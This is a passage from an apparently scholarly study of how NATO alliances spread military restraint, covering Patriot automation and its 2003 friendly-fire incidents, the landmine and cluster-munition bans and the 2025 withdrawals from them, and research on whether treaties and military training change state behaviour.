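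ISAF's technology spread more easily. Its Afghan Mission Network let national contingents see each other's sensor feeds for the first time, according to the European army think tank Finabel (2026). Finabel adds that NATO tends to codify its lessons only after the fact. NATO also codified restraint after the fact, adopting a policy on protecting civilians in July 2016, nearly eight years after the Azizabad airstrike.

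### Patriot and the shrinking decision

The directives worked by making officers take more time. Air defence crews have very little time, and sharing equipment may have led allies to accept less human control in air defence.

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and several other allies operate it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies an object and recommends an engagement, and an operator has to approve the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers wanted an automatic mode because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, and several missiles may arrive at once.

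On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The supposed missile appeared to be diving at the battery, and the battery's crew had about a minute to respond. They fired, killing both British airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

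The crew approved the launch, so the machine did not fire alone. The British board of inquiry found many causes. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had also concentrated on reacting quickly and trusting the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

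On 2 April another Patriot killed an American navy pilot, Nathan White. By later accounts, that system was in automatic mode when a crew readied its launchers, and it fired at a missile that did not exist. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot's operation had been too automatic for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts put these accidents in a longer history in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of twenty-eight air defence systems. They argue that armed forces have automated more of the work since the 1960s without openly deciding how much control a person should keep. The operator still has a button, but has only seconds to judge a computer's conclusion, drawn from more data than a person could review in that time, and does so after long hours of watching the machine be right. Bode and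 Watts think that states have made this limited control normal by using such systems every day, and that it then becomes the standard for acceptable human control in newer weapons.

Such a norm could spread without any government announcing it, because an ally that buys Patriot also gets its modes, its displays and an American training course. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, as Oktenli (2026) notes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*. By then German crews had been operating Patriot for about three decades, and hardly anyone in Berlin thought the two positions clashed. Bode and Watts would say this is the problem, because a definition limited to weapons that operate "entirely without human control" leaves room for a great deal of automation.

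Defenders of the systems reply that the law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions, but does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders can meet these requirements by choosing where to place a battery and which mode to use, and by using it when the airspace is clear. The usual targets are missiles and military aircraft, and operators supervise the system and can stop it. A crew that deliberated over an incoming ballistic missile would act too late to protect the people below, and Patriot's speed has helped protect Ukrainian cities since 2023. On this view, the deaths of 2003 came from bad settings and bad training, which engineers and instructors can correct.

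The reply is convincing about legality but less so about control. A supervisor who has been taught to trust the computer and has a minute to overrule it is supervising only in a fairly limited sense. The British inquiry's findings on training support Bode and Watts on this point.

This case is weaker as evidence about alliances, which are not its main subject. The Soviet Union and later Russia also built heavily automated air defences, without NATO's help. If rivals separately arrived at much the same practice, the speed of missiles explains it better than alliance ties do. NATO probably spread one particular version of the practice, so that a Dutch or Greek crew came to supervise the machine in the same way as an American one, even though its parliament had never debated whether a minute was enough time to do so.

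## Landmine and cluster-munition bans inside the alliance, 1997–2026

The United States usually wrote the rules on nuclear weapons and arms sales, and its allies accepted or evaded them. Most of those allies accepted legal bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, their main supplier, refused. These bans are therefore a test of whether restraint can also spread from the recipients to the supplier.

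### What the treaties forbid

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. He bypassed the UN talks because they needed every state's consent, including that of the heaviest users of mines. Representatives of 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, and it took effect in March 1999. By 2020 every NATO member except the United States had joined, according to Amnesty International USA.

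The Ottawa treaty covers mines that a person sets off by touching them or coming close, but not anti-vehicle mines. Each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer the banned mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, and it may not attach reservations.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) has nearly the same prohibitions as the 1997 landmine ban and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can self-destruct and self-deactivate. Germany, France and Sweden make anti-tank shells that meet these conditions, so they could join the ban and keep the shells.

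The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban, counted twenty-three of NATO's thirty-two members as parties to the convention in mid-2025 (*Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). The other nine were the United States, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Turkey. Of the allies that border Russia, only Norway and Lithuania had ever joined, and Lithuania had just left. This looks like a selection effect, because the convention mostly attracted allies that did not expect to need the weapon.

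### Article 21

The ban on helping others use cluster munitions was awkward for countries that fight alongside Americans. If a Dutch officer under fire in a coalition operation called for air support and an American aircraft dropped cluster bombs, a Dutch court might later ask whether the officer had assisted in the use of a banned weapon. The United States stayed out of the negotiations, but State Department cables published by WikiLeaks show that it lobbied its allies on this point.

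The negotiators' solution was Article 21. Its third paragraph lets parties and their soldiers "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states that might use cluster munitions. Under the fourth, a party still may not make, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Parties must also encourage states outside the treaty to join and try to discourage them from using the weapons. The Dutch officer may therefore ask for air support, but may not ask for cluster bombs if the Dutch alone choose the munitions. The wording is much less clear about a request from a joint headquarters, where several countries share the choice.

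Supporters of the article say it kept allies inside the treaty. Without it, they argue, governments might have had to choose between the ban and their military ties to Washington, and some would have chosen Washington. They can also cite Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), which reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state since it joined the treaty. Forty-two parties have together destroyed about 1.49 million cluster munitions.

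Critics think Article 21 seriously weakened the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2010) argued that the harm from cluster munitions will continue unless the ban on assistance is absolute, including in joint operations. At least thirty-eight states, twelve of them now in NATO, agree that Article 21 does not excuse deliberate help. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have instead supported the view that it can override the ban on assistance. Canada's 2014 law lets a Canadian officer serving with an ally's forces expressly request cluster munitions, provided that Canada does not have exclusive control over the choice.

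The critics' best evidence comes from diplomacy. Around the convention's second review conference, which ended in 2021, those four governments and Lithuania cited Article 21 to argue against unequivocally condemning new cluster-munition use, even though the article directs parties to discourage such use.

The mine ban also casts some doubt on the claim that allies needed a provision like Article 21 of the cluster convention. More allies joined the mine ban than the cluster convention, even though the mine ban has no equivalent article. Britain and Canada did, however, file statements that merely taking part in joint operations would not count as assistance. The comparison is imperfect, because in a coalition war an American aircraft was more likely to drop cluster bombs than American troops were to lay mines. Article 21 probably did help a few close partners to join. It seems to have had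 little effect on what parties did with their own arsenals, and more on what they would tolerate from the United States.

### American weapons on allied soil

Allied bans changed where the United States kept its landmines and cluster munitions. It moved its anti-personnel mines out of Norway in late 2002, shortly before Norway's deadline for destroying stocks, and removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010. The removal from Britain is more surprising, because Britain does not read the Convention on Cluster Munitions as forbidding foreign stockpiles or transit. Evidently, either Britain still did not want the weapons there or the United States wanted to avoid a dispute.

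From July 2023 to October 2024, the United States announced seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, which gave written assurances about their use. German television reported in July 2024 that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany, and had crossed Germany and Poland on the way. *US sending cluster munitions to Ukraine via Germany*, a Responsible Statecraft article by a Human Rights Watch campaigner, reports that a US Army spokesperson confirmed in writing that the depot held two types of 155 mm cluster shell. Poland was not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Germany was, and its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, had said that Germany opposed sending such weapons to Ukraine.

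A government in Germany's position can make two legal arguments. First, the duty to destroy stocks covers only weapons under a party's "jurisdiction and control", and the agreement on American forces in Germany apparently leaves these shells outside both. Second, the convention defines "transfer" as involving a change of title and control as well as physical movement, so, read literally, a shell that stays American until it reaches Ukraine has not been transferred while passing through Germany. Neither argument addresses the separate ban on assistance. At least thirty-four states, including France, Norway and Spain, hold that the convention forbids transit and foreign stockpiling. Seven, including Canada, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and Britain, say it does not, and Germany is not listed in either group.

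German officials told the broadcaster that they could not confirm the weapons were there and did not know whether any had passed through the country. The American spokesperson said the German armed forces received documents listing the contents of shipments from Miesau. There is no public sign that Germany tried to stop the convoys. Stopping them would have delayed shells that Ukraine badly needed, whereas nobody had lost a battle because American stocks were moved out of Norway and Britain in 2010.

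### What the United States did with its own weapons

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports |
| 1997–98 | Bill Clinton declines to sign the ban because of Korea, but aims to join by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that aim and decides to phase out persistent mines, which stay live indefinitely |
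| 2014 | Barack Obama bars use outside the Korean Peninsula and orders the destruction of stocks not meant for it |
| 2020 | Donald Trump cancels Obama's limits |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores them |
| 2024 | Biden approves mines for Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's limits |

Allied influence explains very little of American landmine policy. Every other NATO member was in the mine ban from 2014 to 2024, so their position cannot explain why American policy kept changing. The party in the White House explains the changes much better. The United States also stopped exporting mines five years before the treaty, so some of its restraint had domestic origins.

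American practice on landmines changed less than American policy. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none that the treaty prohibits until 2024. American forces probably gave up little by this restraint, because they spent most of those years fighting insurgents, against whom minefields were of little use. The restraint is therefore weak evidence of allied influence, although laying mines would have made it harder to work with allies that were not allowed to help.

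The United States set aside its restraint on landmines when they became useful. In November 2024 Biden approved mines for Ukraine because, his defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said, the Ukrainians needed things to "help slow down" the Russian effort (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The transfer broke a moratorium on exports that had lasted thirty-two years, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Ukraine was a party to the mine ban treaty, which forbids acquiring the weapon, so the United States was helping Ukraine break a stricter rule than its own.

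In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new mine policy and issued interim rules in a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Pentagon. The interim rules set no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorize mine use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, but they keep the commitment not to use persistent mines. Every activated mine must destroy itself within thirty days and have a back-up that disables it. Forces must record where they lay mines and, unless circumstances prevent it, warn civilians.

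Presidents of both parties have kept the rule against persistent mines through every reversal of U.S. landmine policy since 2004. It looks like a real American norm, though a much narrower one than the allies accepted, and it suits an army that can afford self-destructing mines. The Stimson Center objects that these mines come from stocks last produced in 1997, so nobody can be sure how many will fail to switch off.

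Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The United States has hardly used them since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It last budgeted for new ones in 2007, and its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political difficulty of getting export sales approved. That trend favored the ban, but it seems to be over. In September 2025 the Pentagon contracted with Israel for new cluster munitions, and the Cluster Munition Coalition has found evidence that the United States intends to produce its own again.

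One planned American shell, based on an Israeli design, holds nine submunitions, just below the convention's threshold of ten, though that may be a coincidence. Holding fewer than ten meets only one of the five conditions for exemption, and the coalition thinks such replacements may still fall under the ban.

### The front-line states leave

Lithuania was the first country to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It notified the UN on 6 September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never used, made or stockpiled the weapons, but said it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". More than forty-seven states expressed concern or regret.

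Later that March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would "unanimously recommend withdrawing" from the mine ban too, citing the growing military threat from Russia, according to Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. Finland announced its own plan in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

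*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), finds that Finland left the landmine ban mainly because the war in Ukraine had changed its assessment of Russian strategy and tactics. Finland's demography and economy also played a part, as did political shifts at home and in the United States. The American shift comes closest in this history to a supplier's permissiveness spreading to an ally, but it was a secondary cause. The five countries had also announced their plans to leave several months before Hegseth signed his memorandum.

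At least twenty-two parties to the mine ban responded with concern or criticism, as did the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norway's foreign minister said he regretted Finland's decision. No ally is known to have threatened a penalty, and it is hard to imagine one worth the damage to NATO's defences. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes Finland's move to restart production. Lithuania and Poland also plan to make mines.

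Norway shares a border with Russia and has stayed in both treaties, so exposure to Russia does not by itself determine whether a member leaves. Norway's border is short and remote. Norway also led the negotiations on the cluster convention, and leaving would be harder for a government that had made the ban part of its reputation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the mine ban between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. When these five states joined, a war with Russia seemed unlikely and giving up mines seemed a small sacrifice.

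The treaty did affect how they left. All five gave notice, stated their reasons in public and waited six months, and there is no public evidence that any of them laid mines in the meantime. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, governments that feel obliged to explain themselves still acknowledge a norm. But the legal obligation lasted only until the states that felt most threatened decided they needed mines.

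Under the mine ban treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in 2025 it declared that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift. UN News (2025) reported indications of new mine use by Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently from drones.

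A government can abandon a non-binding declaration without giving notice or waiting. Binding rules at least make a state's change of position public, and in this case they did so before anyone laid a mine. Le Poidevin (2026) observed in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the withdrawals are already part of the setting for talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

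Allies that stayed in the mine ban now have to work out how to operate with allies outside it, a problem that Article 21 was meant to solve for cluster munitions. Sweden interprets the Ottawa treaty strictly, and it leads NATO's land force in northern Finland, where the Finnish army may defend its positions with mines. FOI warns that the two countries will have to find ways of working together quickly. Swedish lawyers may soon have to decide whether a Swedish engineer can help plan a defensive line that Finns will mine.

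## Measuring the effect of training and pledges, 1996–2026

Many allies had little use for mines and cluster munitions when they joined the treaties banning them, so it is hard to say how much the treaties restrained them. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to measure how much of a state's good behaviour comes from pledges or training and how much would have happened anyway.

An invented example with 100 states shows how badly a simple comparison can mislead. In a weapons review, a state's lawyers check whether its armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully. Sixty of the states are inclined to conduct these reviews, and 90% of them do. Of the other forty, 20% do. Someone then circulates a pledge to review weapons, which changes nobody's behaviour. Fifty of the inclined states sign it, and so do ten of the others.

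| | Signed | Of these, review weapons | Did not sign | Of these, review weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined | 50 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Not inclined | 10 | 2 | 30 | 6 |
| All states | 60 | 47 (78%) | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |

Signatories review weapons at a rate of 78% and the rest at 37.5%. The pledge caused none of that gap of about 41 points.

If researchers knew which states were inclined to be careful, they could compare signatories with non-signatories of the same inclination, and the gap would disappear. Nobody can observe an inclination, so researchers use proxies, such as whether a defence ministry has a legal department. Suppose the proxy classifies four in five states correctly. Signatories would still lead non-signatories by about 27 points among the states it marks as careful, and by about 34 points among those it marks as careless. The useless pledge would therefore still appear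 to work after researchers used the proxy to control for carefulness.

### Do treaties change behaviour?

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in making them do so. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended help and transparency instead of penalties.

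Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but argued that it may reflect how easy the commitments were. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds no difference, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that her orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

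They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each can gain by cheating, and only the other's retaliation deters it. A cut of 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the retaliation has to last longer. At an interest rate of 5%, even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

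According to this argument, good compliance without enforcement mostly shows that the treaties were shallow. The argument is weakest in how it measures depth, which requires guessing what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and his co-authors admit that their suggestions for estimating depth are crude.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether a pledge to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) affected how governments behaved. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises to let people obtain foreign currency for imports, interest and other current payments. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF very rarely punishes a breach. Using yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, Simmons found that signatories were as much as 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable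 non-signatories. She attributed the difference to reputation, because investors can see when a government breaks the rule, and a government that promised to follow it has more to lose by breaking it.

But the IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same records. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. That gap may not all be due to the treaty, because among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed.

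Von Stein's correction models a country's tendency to sign the treaty and its tendency to restrict payments. The tendency to sign depends on factors researchers can measure, such as national income, and a remainder, μ, which covers everything else, including the convictions of the country's finance minister. The tendency to restrict payments also depends on measured factors and a remainder, ε. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary regression gives a fair estimate of the treaty's effect. If countries with a high μ tend to have a low ε, the estimate wrongly includes the effect of unmeasured factors that influence both tendencies.

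Von Stein estimated the correlation between the residuals at −0.53 for signatories and, with much less certainty, −0.34 for non-signatories. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening out governments that don't intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them.

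Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that meant its promise when it signed may later be tempted to break it, and the promise then gives it a reason not to. If countries change their policies beforehand so that they can keep the promise, that is also an effect of the treaty.

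Simmons and Hopkins also criticized the statistics. Von Stein's model included a variable that equalled one only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, and this kind of model cannot produce reliable estimates under those conditions. Most of the fall in the estimated effect also came from choices other than the selection correction, chiefly a different way of allowing for the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins switched the correction off and kept everything else in von Stein's model, the effect in the first year was about 14 points, compared with about 10 with the correction on.

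The study paired between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories with countries that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. It also matched them on other traits, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 4 to 43).

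Pairing countries accounts only for measured differences between them, and von Stein's objection was about unmeasured ones. Still, both sides found some effect soon after a country lifted its restrictions or signed the treaty. The treaty probably did lead some governments to keep their commitments for a year or two.

It may also be an unusually favourable case. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the results of 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. For humanitarian and security treaties, among others, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help, much as Downs and his co-authors had suspected.

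### Do the laws of war restrain armies?

An army at war has stronger reasons to break a promise than a finance ministry does. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) estimated how many civilians each side deliberately killed in every war between states from 1900 to 2003, then used regression to find which features of a war or a government were associated with more killing. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer civilians, even if they were democracies or both sides had joined.

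Military strategy and war aims explained much more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and his co-authors think that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

Any count of deliberate killings is rough, because armies hide them and historians disagree about intent. The study is also limited as evidence about alliances, because when a single state led a coalition, as the United States did in the Gulf War of 1991, the researchers recorded only that state's treaty commitments and type of government. If the British had talked the Americans out of a bombing raid, the data could not show it.

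James Morrow measured compliance with the laws of war rather than deaths. He divided the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War into pairs of enemies and scored each side on a four-step scale in separate areas of law, such as the treatment of prisoners, the use of chemical weapons and conduct at sea. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) reports 947 scores based on evidence about the particular war, of which 41% show full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

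In a simple comparison, ratification makes hardly any difference here either. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* describes two effects that appear once the statistics account for the area of law, the type of government and the enemy's conduct. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than democracies that had not, while ratification had little effect on other governments' behaviour. When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, by 28% to 162% in the 2009 analysis. The threat of a response seems to have prevented some violations, though the effect was modest.

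Reciprocity can also leave people without protection. Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, cites German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of prisoners from Western armies died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial doctrine probably explains deaths on that scale better than reciprocity does.

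Identity may matter more widely. *A Particular Difference* (2014) reruns three earlier analyses, including Morrow's and the one by Valentino and his co-authors, and argues that all three overlooked whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. The laws of war began as European rules, and European armies did not always apply them to non-Europeans.

The studies by Morrow and by Valentino and his co-authors conflict less than they appear to. Valentino's group measured the treatment of civilians, which has the worst record of all the areas Morrow scored. Chemical and biological weapons have the best. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. When individuals commit violations, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a government has abandoned the rules or only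 lost control of its troops. The enemy may retaliate either way, and restraint then breaks down on both sides.

Morrow's sources were uneven, and no statistical control fully corrects for the fact that governments choose whether to ratify. A democracy that ratified may already have been more careful. Chilton adds that the data cover only wars between states, which have become less common, and that almost every state now belongs to the Geneva Conventions. Ratifying them therefore no longer distinguishes careful states from careless ones. Chilton reads Morrow as arguing that treaties reveal what states are willing to do, and that pressing a reluctant state to ratify makes its ratification less informative. This is close to von Stein's view of the IMF.

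Morrow found very little restraint for its own sake. In a small number of cases, one side largely kept the rules while the other broke them often, but the restrained side usually had little means to retaliate. He counted only seven cases in which a state seemed to have chosen not to retaliate in kind, all involving the treatment of the wounded.

Friendly governments may be able to pressure a state at war into restraint when its own principles do not restrain it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2014 article, argues that states outside a war can induce those fighting it to spare civilians. The threat works when the warring government thinks outside democracies have both the will and the means to punish it. Allies and trading partners have the best means, since they have something to withhold. This is the most encouraging argument in this literature for anyone who hopes that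 alliances spread restraint, but the restraint it describes comes from dependence on other states. The government at war is watching how its friends react, as Ukraine did with American missiles, and may hold no view of its own about the rule.

### Does training change officers?

Training at least reaches the people who fire the weapons, but it is harder to study than ratification because there is no official date when a whole country accepts a course's contents.

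Gheciu (2005), in *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?*, examined NATO's work in Central and Eastern Europe after the Cold War, mainly in the Czech Republic and Romania. She argued that the alliance not only offered membership as a reward but also taught and persuaded people there to accept liberal-democratic ideas about security, such as civilian control of the armed forces. The teaching depended on several conditions, including that both sides recognised NATO as the teacher and the candidates as pupils.

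Gheciu's evidence, which includes the interviews listed in *NATO in the “New Europe”*, is useful for tracing how an argument persuaded someone, but less useful for ruling out the desire to join NATO as the motive. Both countries badly wanted to join, and an official seeking membership will say the right things whether or not he believes them. The two cases also provide no comparison with similar countries that NATO did not teach. Hungary, which joined at the same time as the Czech Republic and received similar instruction, later weakened its courts and independent press. The norms also concern how a democracy runs its army, and barely cover whom the army may bomb.

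Statistical studies cover more countries but usually measure outcomes even further from the battlefield. Atkinson (2006), in *Constructivist Implications of Material Power*, compared states' contacts with the US military from 1972 to 2000 with changes in their political systems. Countries with more contact tended to become more liberal, which Atkinson took as evidence that foreign officers adopted American ideas and brought them home. But the US chooses its partners, and if it sends more invitations to countries that are already liberalizing, the contacts will look effective even if they had no effect, for the same reason as the useless weapons pledge.

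By contrast, Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, found that the more officers a country had sent to courses under two American programmes for foreign officers, the more likely it was to suffer a military coup. Their data covered 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They argue that training strengthens the army against the government, even if the courses teach officers to obey civilians. A ruler who receives money or equipment can divert some of it to guarding against coups, but the officers keep the skills and contacts they gain from training.

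McLauchlin, Seymour and Martel's *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (2022) has since narrowed this finding. They reran the analysis of coups with far more complete training records, and the link held for only one American programme, which accounts for a small part of all US training. It is therefore hard to say that training in general causes coups or has any other effect, since programmes range from a year at a staff college to a few weeks of shooting practice.

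In July 2023 General Moussa Salaou Barmou joined the officers who overthrew Niger's elected president. Critics of American training programmes often cite him because he had attended American military schools and led special forces that the United States supported. However, the programmes pick promising officers, who tend to end up with enough troops to stage a coup whether or not they receive the training.

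Adam Casey's *Up in Arms* (2024) provides a better comparison, between autocrats the United States backed during the Cold War and those the Soviet Union backed. Soviet advisers helped their clients put party officials and informers inside the army, and those armies seldom turned on their rulers. American advisers favoured a professional army that ran its own affairs, and American clients were more exposed to coups. If Casey is right, how a supplier organises an ally's army can matter more than the values it teaches that army.

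Researchers have studied human rights as well as coups. In *Military Aid and Human Rights*, Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell (2017) separated American assistance by programme and concluded that its effects on human rights differed by type of assistance. A country's total aid therefore hides these differences. Their results depend on comparing countries that the United States selected for assistance, and national human-rights scores mix the army's conduct with that of the police and the prisons.

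*Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (Dube and Naidu, 2015) avoids part of the selection problem by comparing municipalities within one country, Colombia. When American military aid rose, attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups, which often colluded with the army, increased more in municipalities with a military base than in those without one. Guerrilla attacks showed no such pattern. The aid came with human-rights conditions, including the Leahy law, but some of it seems to have reached people those conditions did not cover. The study measures the effect of aid as a whole, so it cannot show whether the trained soldiers themselves behaved better or worse.

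### When two lessons conflict

Most of this research assumes that training teaches a single lesson that officers either learn or don't. Renanah Miles Joyce asked what they do when two lessons conflict. After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States helped build a new army there and taught its soldiers to respect human rights and to obey the civilian government. Those lessons would conflict if the government ordered soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd.

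In *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022), Joyce describes an experiment within a survey of Liberian soldiers. Randomly chosen soldiers considered a situation in which human rights and civilian control conflicted. They gave slightly less priority to human rights, and considerably more to keeping the army together, than the others did. The shift was stronger among soldiers with more American training.

Because the situations were randomly assigned, selection cannot explain why soldiers responded differently to them. It could explain the difference between soldiers with more and less training, since the courses were not randomly assigned. Survey answers are also not the same as conduct in front of a crowd. Even so, the experiment suggests a reason other than bad faith or inattention why trained armies disappoint their trainers. The soldiers may have learned everything they were taught but then had to choose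 which of those lessons to follow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross was more hopeful in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which included research on the Australian and Philippine armies. It found that training in the laws of war can increase restraint if it is intensive and commanders build the law into doctrine and discipline. It also argued that restraint lasts longer when soldiers see it as part of who they are, not only as a legal duty, and warned that a unit's informal habits can influence soldiers as much as any classroom training.

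NATO may be creating a similar conflict with its targeting software. An officer may learn in one course that slow decisions lose wars, and in another that a careful officer checks for civilians. These norms will conflict when the list of targets is long. Joyce's results suggest that the officer may then do what colleagues in the same headquarters expect.

### From binding treaties to declarations

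The declarations on military AI are not treaties, and no parliament ratifies them, so they are easy for governments to join. Simmons and Hopkins expect a government to find a treaty harder to make than an announcement, because it has to win over people who want to limit what it can do as well as people who like the policy. This difficulty allows a treaty to screen out governments that are unlikely to comply.

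A declaration that foreign ministries can easily endorse does much less to separate careful states from others. In the example of the hundred states, suppose that 80% of each group signs. Signatories and non-signatories then review weapons at the same rate, 62%, so the gap between them disappears. The pledge itself still has no effect on reviews. Allies therefore learn little from such a pledge about which of their partners are careful.

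A non-binding text might also attract more democracies because their leaders need not worry that voters will punish them for breaking it. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, a study of environmental agreements, argue that this worry makes democratic leaders hesitate over binding texts. But in Morrow's data, democracies were the governments whose behaviour was associated with ratification, and one of his two main explanations is that their leaders fear voters. If a non-binding text removes that fear, it may not have the same effect on behaviour.

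Aerial bombing is the one area in Morrow's data that resembles a declaration. He treats it as a subject on which states shared a norm against indiscriminate attacks but had no treaty in force. Democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns of the twentieth century, and leaving bombing out of the analysis removes about a third of the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty. Overall, the record on bombing was better than the record on prisoners, perhaps because officers control aircraft more closely than they control infantry. However, Hamburg and Tokyo were bombed despite a widely shared belief that bombing cities was wrong.

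Non-binding promises sometimes work. In 1987 the governments around the North Sea pledged that by 1995 they would roughly halve the amounts of certain dangerous substances reaching it. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, count the North Sea declarations among the more effective agreements they studied. They think governments were willing to promise more because the text was not legally binding. The pledge also set an amount and a deadline, and ministers knew they would have to meet again and report their figures to one another.

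How much of this could happen with military AI depends on what a pledge covers. A defence ministry carries out weapons reviews centrally and can document them, so allies can ask to see the procedure. Central control makes these reviews similar to the decision to issue gas. Checking a target is closer to the treatment of civilians, because many officers decide separately and out of sight how long to spend on it. Reciprocity is unlikely to help with either practice, since in Morrow's account it works between enemies, and Russia has not endorsed the declarations.

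A real effect would also be hard to detect. Simmons and Hopkins had public records going back three decades but fewer than fifty pairs of countries, and they could only estimate the effect of Article VIII at between 4 and 43 points. The military AI declarations have a few dozen signatories each and are less than four years old, and defence ministries seldom publish how their officers use the software.

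## Common principles for military AI, 2012–2024

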